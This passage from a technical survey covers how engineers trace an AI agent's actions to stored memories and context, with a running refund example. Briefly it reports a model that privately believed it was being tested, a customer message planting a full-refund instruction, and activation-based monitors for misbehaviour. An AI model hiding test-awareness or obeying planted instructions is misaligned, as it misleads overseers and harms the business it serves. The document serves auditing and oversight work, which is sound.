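In the fitness case, a user told a trainer agent about a knee injury from squats, and the agent later recommended gentle exercises. The agent's earlier reply about the injury had the highest gain, not the user's original message. A component can therefore score highly for repeating or developing information that came from elsewhere, and the engineer may need provenance records to find the source.

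### How much the eight runs establish

To measure accuracy, Qian and colleagues asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. A sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. The table shows how often the top-ranked sentences included at least one correct sentence.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
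| Leave-one-out (AttriBoT's code) | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

Qian and colleagues don't state how many components these averages cover, but 0.9375 is 15/16 and 0.8125 is 13/16, which would fit two components from each of the eight runs. If so, the lead of drop and hold is a difference of two components and could easily be chance. With 15 correct out of 16, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate runs from 70% to nearly 100%.

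The human annotators are a greater limitation. They judged what had probably mattered by reading the run, which couldn't show them what the agent would have done without a given sentence. Requiring all five to agree favours obvious sentences, so a method could do well by picking out whatever looked relevant and would lose points for finding a subtle influence. The test also covered only components that the gain had already selected, so it doesn't show how often the gain selects the right one.

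The gains depend on the order in which the agent retrieves the memories. Suppose it retrieves M-087 in one step and the redundant M-093 in a later one. M-087 gets a gain of 2.08 and M-093 gets zero, and reversing the order would reverse the scores. M-410 and M-415 are jointly necessary, so whichever arrives second gets all the credit. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over orders. Using the actual order is defensible for the redundant pair, because the refund was already likely when M-093 arrived, but there is no good reason to give M-410 zero credit when it arrives first.

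The sentence scores also leave out everything that happened after the chosen component. If the customer replied, "I don't want money, I just want to know where it is," and the agent refunded her anyway, the scores for M-087 would not reflect that message. A sentence that made a refund likely at step 2 might have had no effect by step 6.

### A larger test with different questions

Two larger collections of annotated runs appeared in the second half of 2026. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 1,300 runs, covering proper actions, unsafe ones and refusals, and uses gains and leave-one-out as baselines. Each run has exactly one "primary" cause, with an optional chain of other contributing components. This makes scoring simple, but an annotator faced with two redundant memories would have to choose one as primary.

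Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, object that one action can have several explanations. For example, the policy that permits a refund and the message that supplied the order number may be in different steps. Their dataset therefore pairs each action with a question, such as which policy governed it or where a value came from. The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, and three small open models did the scoring. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated source first.

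| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Leave-one-out | 45% | 32% | 34% |
| Gain | 26% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 38% | 57% | 54% |

These figures are far below those of Qian and colleagues, but the tests differ. Here the methods had to choose among all the steps in a run, rather than among sentences in a component that had already scored highly. They used small models instead of the one that acted, and they did not receive the question because their original versions don't take one as input. The gain's result with Granite is worse than random guessing, so it must have consistently ranked some other step first. It ranked the right source in its top three 42% of the time.

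The annotated source also isn't necessarily the text with the most influence. Liu and colleagues define it as the step where the relevant basis for the action first takes effect, and say that this differs from a causal account of the model's computation. In one run, the agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12, used it in an update at step 17, and used it again in the action under review. Their method chose step 17, which is fairly counted as an error when the question is about origin. But the model may well have copied the code from that more recent step. Later mentions like this made up 73% of the method's wrong answers to questions about where a value came from.

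Even the annotations were sometimes debatable. For 246 of the full collection's 1,396 questions, at least one reviewer flagged another source as also plausible, and the reviewers then had to agree on an answer.

### Gradients from a substitute model

Liu and colleagues' method needs only the recorded run and a small open model. For the question "Why did the agent issue a refund?", it would write an alternative action that does not commit to a refund and present the two actions as options A and B. It measures how strongly the small model favours the real action, then swaps the labels and averages the two results. Call this average $J$. A gradient shows how sensitive $J$ is to each token in the run, and a second factor favours tokens whose meaning is close to the question:

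$$\text{score}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \, \exp(R_i / \tau).$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $R_i$ is its similarity to the question, and $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts. The method adds up the token scores in each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't score higher merely because they are long.

It took two to three seconds per question, while the other methods took six to 16. A version that combined all three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole run. The combined version did better than Claude on questions about policy (86% to 54%) but worse on questions about where a value came from (37% to 68%).

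Scores from a substitute model may not measure what influenced the model that acted. Liu and colleagues also compared substitutes with the original model, using runs by Qwen3.5-9B, whose internals they could read. Two Granite models chose the same actions as Qwen much less often than Qwen itself did, yet their gradients ranked the annotated sources higher than Qwen's did. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a substitute doesn't need to behave like the original. It also suggests that the scores reflect what the text of the run makes relevant more than what drove that particular model. An auditor could use the scores to find the right passages to read, but they don't prove that M-087 influenced the shop's agent.

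### Attention and gradients inside the agent's model

An investigator with access to the model that acted can inspect internal signals such as its attention weights. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the average attention to a sentence measured its influence almost as well as ContextCite did for Llama-3-8B, but much worse for Phi-3-mini. Because attention's reliability varies between models, an investigator would have to check it against the effects of removing text before relying on it.

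One reason is that a token's internal representation changes from layer to layer, and by the later layers it contains information from many earlier positions. If the model draws on the last word of M-140 in a later layer, it may be using information from M-087. A high weight also doesn't show what the model did with the information, since it could have processed the five-star ratings and then discounted them.

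Here, as in the tests of lessons and episodes, gradients have the weakness that they reflect tiny changes to the text, not the loss of a whole memory. They also need a lot of computer memory. When Qian and colleagues tried gradient scores on their runs, the longer cases needed more than was available, so their gradient results cover only the cases that finished.

### Translating internal activity into text

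A newer approach turns a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into readable sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

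The method needs no examples of correct descriptions, but training doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they helped find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

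Suppose a description of the shop agent's activations, taken just before the refund, included the fact that customers give refunds five stars. That would be evidence that the model represented the ratings at that moment, even if its written reasoning mentioned only the delay. It wouldn't show that the ratings led to the refund, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it. It also wouldn't show that the information came from M-087 rather than from another record or from training. But the engineer could use the description to decide what to test, then remove M-087 and see whether the description changes and whether the refund becomes less likely.

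Such tools may become more necessary as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decision. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is about detecting misbehaviour in general. Tracing one refund to one memory is a narrower task, and a plausible but inaccurate description could easily send the investigator to the wrong record.

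### What users of hosted models can't measure

Many companies use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. They send it a prompt and receive a reply, without access to the model itself. The methods differ in how much more than that they need:

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Reruns | Permission to send edited prompts and read the replies |
| Leave-one-out, ContextCite, gains, drop and hold | The probability of a recorded action under an edited prompt |
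| Attention, gradients, translated activations | The model's internal values |
| Gradients from a substitute | The full record of the run and any suitable open model |

The second row requires a service that can score text the customer supplies. A service that reports probabilities for the tokens it has just generated may not do this. If the model writes a tracking link after the edited prompt, the engineer can't use the probabilities of those tokens to work out how likely the refund was. She needs the service to score the old reply, and the provider decides whether to offer that. Otherwise, she can estimate the probability of a refund only by sampling many replies and counting the refunds.

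A team that runs an open model on its own computers can use every method in the table. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made translators for several popular open models. If the team's agent runs on Claude, only Anthropic can read the activations, so the team would have to ask Anthropic to investigate its own product.

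## How is a memory's influence followed through a long run?

A score for one recorded action can miss a memory that influenced the agent many steps earlier. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves M-087, the record of two well-rated refunds, at step 2 and plans to issue a refund. Because of that plan, it looks up the customer's payment at step 3 instead of the courier's tracking page. The payment turns out to be refundable, and the agent refunds it at step 4.

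The measured effect of M-087 depends on when the engineer removes it. If she removes it just before step 4, the plan and the payment record stay in the prompt, and the agent will probably still pay. If she removes it at step 2 and lets the run continue, the agent may never plan a refund.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

The total effect of altering a step is the change in the final outcome when later steps may respond. The direct effect is the change when later steps stay as they were. The mediated effect is the remainder, which travels through the later steps:

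$$\text{mediated} = \text{total} - \text{direct}.$$

Assume for simplicity that with M-087 in the prompt, the agent always makes the same plan and the same lookup. The invented refund rates might then be:

| What the engineer does | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves M-087 in place | 0.80 |
| Removes M-087 but keeps the plan and the lookup | 0.70 |
| Removes M-087 and lets the agent redo the plan and the lookup | 0.30 |

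The removal has a total effect of −0.50, of which −0.10 is direct and −0.40 is mediated. A test at the final step alone would have found only the −0.10. Knowing the split also gives the engineer an alternative to deleting M-087, which is to make the agent read the tracking page before it plans a refund.

The subtraction can mislead when an action depends on having both a memory and a later step. Suppose the refund probability is 0.8 if the agent has both M-087 and a plan to refund, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing M-087 lowers the probability by 0.7 whether or not the plan stays, so the direct effect equals the total effect and the mediated effect is zero. Yet changing only the plan would also lower the probability by 0.7. The same double counting arose with M-410 and M-415, the two notes that led to a refund only together.

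In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the effect of changing one action into two parts that always add up to the total effect. One part travels through later decisions, and the other travels through the state of the world. They measure the first part from the original run. They measure the second from the altered run, by undoing the change to the world while keeping the altered decisions.

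In the paper's main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the system at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect comes from changes in what the clinician and the AI would have done next, and 54% from changes in the patient's condition. For the shop, a similar split would separate the effect of the agent's later choices from the effect of changes outside the agent, such as a different message from the customer.

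Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame. A clinician may be able to foresee how a drug affects a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. They would therefore leave out the part that passes through the AI's responses, which lowers the clinician's share of the blame for the action from 100% to 73.5%. Their figures depend on an assumption about how chance enters each step, because several models can fit the same records but give different results for what would have happened.

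### A chain in which two steps do nothing

Mahale uses a small constructed example to show that even the total effect can mislead, depending on how one treats chance in the later steps. It is a chain of four steps, each of which chooses 0 or 1:

1. An idle step flips a fair coin, and nothing depends on the result.
2. A retrieval flips a fair coin.
3. A second idle step flips a fair coin, and again nothing depends on it.
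4. A tool call copies the retrieval's choice with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

If $r$ is the retrieval's choice and $t$ is the tool call's, the outcome is

$$y = 0.5\,r + 0.5\,t.$$

In the run under investigation, the choice was 1 at both the retrieval and the tool call, so $y = 1$. The investigator tests each step by redrawing its choice from the same coin or rule and measuring how far the average outcome moves from 1.

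Suppose she redraws a step and every step after it. The retrieval comes after the first idle step, so redrawing the idle step also redraws the retrieval. The retrieval now chooses 1 only half the time, the average outcome falls to 0.5, and the idle step scores −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval also gives −0.50. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so she can't distinguish the idle step from the decisive retrieval by adding reruns.

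Alternatively, she can keep the original randomness, though this takes some care with a real model. Each later step then reuses its random draw from the original run, so its choice changes only if something it depends on has changed. Redrawing the first idle step now has no effect, so that step scores exactly 0. The retrieval still scores −0.50, because the tool call copied it in the original run and copies it again.

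| Step | Later steps sampled afresh | Original randomness kept | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

To find the direct effect of the retrieval, the investigator redraws the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1. The average outcome is then 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. Half of the total effect therefore passes through the tool call.

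Holding the tool call fixed can create a combination of steps that would rarely occur in a real run. When the redrawn retrieval chooses 0, the tool call would normally choose 1 only 10% of the time. The same problem arises if the engineer removes M-087 but keeps a plan that the agent would rarely have made without it. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the fixed steps would have been after the change. If they are unlikely, the mediated effect is best read as a rough range instead of an exact figure.

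### When a decisive retrieval scores zero

Keeping the original randomness can also miss a retrieval's influence. In about one run in ten, the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval chose 1 and the tool call chose 0, so $y = 0.5$. If the investigator switches the retrieval to 0 and keeps the tool call's draw, the tool call switches to 1 and $y$ is still 0.5. The retrieval therefore scores exactly 0, the same as the idle steps.

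The retrieval does affect the outcome in these runs. With the tool call held at 0, redrawing the retrieval lowers the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.25. But redrawing it also has an effect of +0.25 through the tool call, which cancels the direct effect of −0.25. Resampling the later steps also gives the retrieval a score of zero on these runs. Mahale checked 300 runs and found 18 in which the tool call had reversed the retrieval, and the retrieval scored zero in all 18.

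The cancellation is exact only because the two paths have equal weight. If the weights in the formula for $y$ were 0.4 and 0.6, the retrieval's effect on such a run would be 0.1 in size, a fifth of its size on other runs.

M-087 could have opposing effects too. It might make the agent more willing to give refunds, but also lead it to search for the rules on late parcels and find M-305, which allows a refund only if the courier confirms a loss. If the two effects cancel, removing M-087 leaves the refund rate unchanged, and the engineer may decide that the record is harmless. But M-087 could raise the refund rate as soon as someone changes the search so that M-305 no longer appears.

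### Why a mediated share can exceed one

An investigator might want to report how much of a memory's influence travelled through later steps as a share of the total:

$$\text{mediated share} = \frac{|\text{mediated effect}|}{|\text{total effect}|}.$$

In the first refund example, the mediated share is 0.40/0.50, or 80%. But when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs, the total can be smaller than either. In another of Mahale's chains, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated share is 0.40/0.30, or 133%.

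A step that acts only through later steps has a share of exactly 100%, so ranking steps by share would place it below the retrieval with opposing effects. Mahale had committed to this ranking in a published plan before noticing the problem, which statisticians have known about for roughly thirty years. Mahale now treats the share as undefined when the effects oppose each other, and reports how many such cases there are. Reporting the direct and mediated effects separately, with their signs, avoids the problem.

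All of Mahale's figures come from constructed models whose correct answers can be worked out by hand. Mahale also designed an experiment for a live system but had no such system available. The chains prove that these errors are possible but don't show how often they occur in deployed agents.

### Finding the point of commitment

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is open-source software that reruns recorded agent runs with changes. It has five operations:

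- Draw a step's action again from the same model.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the history that the agent reads at a step.
- Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

The engineer could test M-087 by editing the history or, if the agent searches its store with a tool, by replacing the search result. To find the decisive step in a run, the software resamples each step in turn, lets the agent continue with fresh randomness, and estimates how much the rate of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

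This creates the problem in Mahale's first column, where an irrelevant early step scores highly because redrawing it also redraws the decisive one. Shah addresses this by treating the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero as the decisive one. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because redrawing any later step makes no clear difference.

In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The lookup may appear to matter because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Redrawing the decision can also prevent the refund. By the time the agent calls the tool, it is carrying out that decision, so the rule selects the decision.

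Shah checked the software on simulated runs with known causes. The rule found the decisive middle step in a three-step run. In another run, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for a third. The values added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. These checks are good evidence that the calculations work on simple models. The demonstrations with agents used simulated tools, and Shah left measuring direct effects to later work.

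Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 random runs of the four-step chain, and it identified the tool call every time. When Mahale kept the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 runs, so the two methods gave different results for those runs. In the other eight, the retrieval's two effects cancelled, so the tool call had the largest effect.

Shah's rule and Mahale's measure answer different questions, so Mahale doesn't conclude that the rule is wrong. Shah's rule finds the last step where another draw could still have changed the outcome. The tool call qualifies because it always had a 10% chance of going the other way. If the tool call had copied the retrieval every time, the rule would have picked the retrieval instead. Mahale's measure finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. An engineer deciding where to put a last check before a payment needs Shah's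 rule, but Mahale's measure is more relevant if she wants to know whether the retrieved memory led to the payment.

The step that Shah's rule selects can also change with the number of reruns. On the run in the table, the tool call scores only −0.05, so with few reruns its interval may include zero, and the rule will then select an earlier step. That could even be the second idle step, which also scores −0.05 when later steps are resampled.

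### Reruns that succeed without a correction

Fresh randomness can also change the outcome of runs with real language models. Canale and Soulis took failed runs from their simulated back office, picked a step at random, replayed the agent's own action there and let the agent continue. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, although nobody had corrected anything. An investigator who compared the continuations only with the original failures would think that the randomly chosen steps mattered.

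Once Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of comparison runs with the same original action, the random steps have an effect of −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

CausalFlow, which calls a step responsible if any of three replacements leads to success, has no such comparison. Bonagiri and colleagues replace one step, keep everything before it and rerun all later steps. If an irrelevant replacement had a 27.7% chance of success and the three attempts were independent, the method would call the step responsible 62% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, since the 27.7% figure comes from different tasks and agents, but the calculation shows why the comparison runs are necessary.

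Even with comparison runs, the step where a repair works may be far from the step where the mistake began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Their score gives as much credit for correcting the amount at step 40 as for making the agent read the policy at step 5.

### Evidence that matters only for the next search

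Text can be essential to a run without containing anything that looks like a reason for the final action. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied this with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. In one case, the agent was asked to name the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming.

The first search found a passage stating that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. It didn't mention her party, so the passage alone wasn't enough to answer the question. But the agent needed the name from it to search for Lingle, and that search led to the answer.

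Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured such effects on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, using an agent built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They deleted the passages the agent had read one at a time, each time keeping everything before that point and rerunning the rest of the search. They combined three measures of harm: a worse final answer, a next search that found less of the needed evidence, and more turns. The combined score measures a total effect, because the agent could respond to the deletion in every later step.

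They also gave each passage to a model with no search history and measured how much it improved the answer. This improvement had almost no correlation with the passage's usefulness in the search (−0.026 over 23,322 observations). In 35.7% of the observations, deleting the passage harmed the search even though the passage hadn't helped the model with no search history. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages bridge evidence.

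The 35.7% is less informative than it looks, because the expected share would be 35.6% if the two scores were unrelated. The isolated reader benefited from only 3.3% of the passages, so almost any passage whose deletion did harm would count as a bridge. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replaced the reader with two standard search scores and used only the passages on which those scores agreed, the share was 27.2%, again with almost no correlation.

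The share also doesn't prove that about a third of passages were helpful overall. On average, answers were slightly better after a deletion. Some deletions probably just sent the agent on a different search, which then went better or worse by chance. The experiment didn't compare deletions with a harmless edit, such as rewording the passage, which could have shown how often this happened.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues think passages like the one about Lingle help by supplying a name for the next search. Names more common in the relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, since the agent might have used some of those names anyway. They also expected the useful names to come mainly from bridge passages, but the results on that were inconclusive.

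The same can happen with memories. M-212 explains how to find a tracking link and doesn't mention refunds, so a judge looking for reasons to pay would overlook it. But the agent might use it to find the courier's page, learn that the parcel is only delayed, and therefore not issue a refund. The engineer can detect this only by removing M-212 before the lookup and having the agent repeat the lookup.

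### Following an error into later conversations

A memory's influence can also continue after the run ends. Behnam and Wang describe how this usually happens. Writing a record changes the store, which changes what a later search retrieves, and the retrieved text changes the agent's output. In their tests on LoCoMo, this process failed at the search step, which never retrieved 67% of the memories needed for the answers.

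An error can also reach later conversations through the user. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that the courier has lost her parcel. The agent may store that claim and act on it next week. The customer may also believe it and write back asking for a refund. Correcting the stored record would keep the agent from acting on the stored claim, but the customer could still repeat the error in a later conversation.

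Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated the two routes. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each between an assistant with memory and a simulated user. At turn 3, they wrote two versions of the assistant's reply that differed in one claim, which was right in one version and wrong in the other. They could then give one version to the software that updates the memory and the other to the simulated user who writes the next question:

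| Version given to the memory | Version given to the user | How the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | It doesn't |
| Wrong | Correct | Through memory |
| Correct | Wrong | Through the next question |
| Wrong | Wrong | Through both |

This 2×2 design makes it possible to measure each route separately. If $Y_{ec}$ is how often the error later appears when it enters only through memory, and the other terms follow the same pattern ($e$ for the erroneous version, $c$ for the correct one), the effects are

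$$\text{memory} = Y_{ec} - Y_{cc}, \qquad \text{question} = Y_{ce} - Y_{cc}, \qquad \text{both} = Y_{ee} - Y_{cc}.$$

Subtracting the first two from the third gives the interaction, by the same calculation that separates redundant memories from jointly necessary ones.

Xiao and colleagues followed the error for 12 turns with two models, each with 7 billion parameters. When it entered through both routes, it appeared more often than in the error-free conversations by these amounts:

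| Where the error appeared | Qwen2.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply, one turn later | 58.4 points | 64.2 points |
| Ordinary reply, 12 turns later | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Answer to a direct question about the claim, one turn later | 94.4 points | 76.7 points |

One turn later, the error was also in the memory in every case, an effect of 1.0, because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the wrong claim had entered the memory (125 for one model and 120 for the other). More usefully, they found that the error disappeared from ordinary replies faster than from the memory, so an assistant can stop repeating a false claim just because nobody asks about it, and repeat it when someone does.

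The memory route had a larger effect than the question route on what stayed in the memory, on answers to direct questions, and on the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. The interaction between the two routes was mostly negative or close to zero, which suggests that their effects overlap. If memory alone is enough to make the assistant repeat the error, a misleading question can add little.

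These figures are all total effects of the route by which the error entered. Xiao and colleagues let each conversation develop freely after the first step, so an error that entered through memory could appear in a reply and then shape the user's next question. The memory figures therefore include some influence that passed through later questions.

How long the error stayed in memory also depended on how the memory worked. In the main tests, the assistant rewrote one summary after every turn, and the error gradually faded from it. When the software instead stored each turn as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones, the wrong entry stayed in memory and its effect remained high.

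### Repairing the memory and the conversation

Xiao and colleagues also tested three repairs with Qwen2.5 and the rewritten summary. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to the error-free version. They then measured how much of the error's remaining effect on direct questions each repair removed:

| What they restored | Reduction in the remaining effect |
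|---|---|
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory accounted for most of the improvement, which is consistent with the larger effect of that route. But the researchers had a clean copy of every conversation, which the shop lacks. Its engineer can correct the stored claim that the parcel is lost and have the agent tell the customer, but the customer will still have heard the original claim.

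The agent may also have learned from a record's effects before anyone repairs the record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error's propagation, when a stored mistake affects behaviour, from its reproduction, when the agent writes that influence into a new general lesson. For example, M-087 might lead to a refund that earns five stars, and the agent might then write a lesson that refunds please customers. That lesson may not quote M-087, so the engineer would have to trace it through the refund.

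Influence can also build up from many earlier tasks. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents did one, three or ten tasks of the same kind before a change made that experience outdated. They then faced a final task that needed the earlier experience. They succeeded 97% to 100% of the time when the experience was valid, but when it was outdated, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten.

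Agents with outdated experience succeeded less often than agents with valid experience, but more often than agents with no earlier task, which succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time. The engineer should therefore test a corrected version of an outdated memory before deleting it. Outdated experience also lowered success when the agents kept it in a memory file, retrieved parts of that file or saved it as a reusable program.

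## When can a rerun be trusted to match the original run?

Every test that reruns the agent assumes that the engineer can restore the conditions from just before the refund. Suppose the agent issued the refund on Tuesday and she starts her reruns on Friday. If she only resends the customer's message and the agent replies with a tracking link instead, anything that has changed since Tuesday could be the reason.

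| What she has to restore | What may have changed by Friday |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Someone has reworded the agent's instructions |
| Memory store | M-087 is now at version 4, and a new search returns different records |
| Model | The provider has updated it under the same name |
| Random draws | The software picks different tokens, and different tool calls fail |
| Tool state | The payment system lists the order as already refunded |
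| Outside world | The courier's page shows that the parcel has arrived |

Which items in the table she needs depends on the test. If she edits Tuesday's saved prompt and looks only at the next action, she doesn't need the old memory store, because the agent won't search it. Once the agent starts using its tools again, she needs everything in the table.

### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

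Two settings, temperature and seed, seem to remove chance from a model's output. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The seed is the number the software uses to generate its random draws, so the same seed produces the same sequence of draws.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 test in which a large Qwen3 model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

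Rounding can make a rerun differ from the original run. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

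Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard one. The fix works only while the hardware and software versions stay the same. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, now has a version of the fix, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A team can also avoid the problem by running an open model on its own computer, one request at a time. Shah found that a model run this way with a fixed seed replays exactly.

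Another drawback of temperature zero is that it changes the agent under test. Suppose the choice between a refund and a tracking link depends on one token, and removing M-087 lowers the chance of a refund from 0.80 to 0.60. At temperature zero, the agent picks the refund every time with or without the record, so M-087 appears to have no effect.

### What hosted models offer

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023. OpenAI says in its guide that replies will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a code identifying the server's configuration all match, but it does not guarantee this. Microsoft warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the code match.

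Newer services may offer less control. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the company's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. OpenAI's current reference says only that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting.

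Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to reproduce replies from a hosted model by sending identical requests with the same seed. None of the four replies they could compare matched the original. All 34 replies from a server they controlled did match. These results suggest that teams using a hosted model shouldn't count on exact replay, although the hosted sample is very small and the service may have silently discarded the seed.

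### Identical snapshots that led to different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want stricter evidence for any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history. They think the investigator should freeze the run at the relevant point, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. The investigator should also measure how well an unchanged rerun from the frozen point matches the original run, and report the result, which they call a replay certificate. They would also accept a less demanding method if someone had checked its accuracy against such tests.

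Several studies rerun agents from the middle of a run, including DoVer, CausalFlow, *Who&When Pro* and Causal Agent Replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of them reports measuring the kind of match its claims require. Shah's software can report how often replayed actions match the originals, but the paper gives no figure.

Their attempt to find causes without reruns failed. In the comparison of recorded attacks mentioned earlier, the adjusted odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high when the harmful text arrived in a service's response as when it was already in the agent's files, memories or tool descriptions. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the true effect could be to lower or raise the odds.

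They also tried to compare only the runs in which they could find where the agent first read the harmful text. They found that point in 97% of the runs with service responses but in only 69% of the others. Because 69% was below the 70% minimum they had set before seeing the results, they declared the comparison unusable. Memory carried the harmful text in only 15 of the 266 tasks, too few for a separate analysis.

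Pakhomov and Nijkamp next tested whether restoring a saved state is enough to reproduce a run. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program with access to the right answers replaced the language model and repeated any call that failed. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared what followed with the continuation of the live run.

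| Comparison | Different at 5% failures | Different at 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Run rebuilt by repeating every earlier step, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the random stream's position, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Each snapshot matched the saved state byte for byte, and each restored run had the same seed as the live one. But a seed fixes a long list of random numbers, and the snapshot didn't record how far down the list the live run had got. If the live run had used 30 numbers, it went on to the 31st, while the restored copies started again from the first. The copies agreed with one another because they all restarted at the same point. They matched the live run about as often as two unrelated sequences of failures would match each other.

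An engineer who checked her snapshots by comparing restored copies would therefore have found nothing wrong. Comparing final scores wouldn't have helped either, because the program repeated failed calls until they worked, so the final score never differed. These retries also limit what the experiment proves, because a language model might instead respond to a failed payment by apologising, trying another tool or giving up. Nobody has measured how much such mismatches change a real agent's behaviour.

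A restore can also fail completely without an error message. In a second environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the version in its working memory. They noticed the failure only because they compared the restored data with the saved data.

### Exact replay and repeated sampling

The engineer needs exact replay only for questions about a particular run, such as whether a step would still have gone the same way with the same random draws. Repeated sampling is enough to estimate how much M-087 raises the chance of a refund. Those reruns must produce each kind of action as often as Tuesday's system would have, but they don't have to match Tuesday's run word for word.

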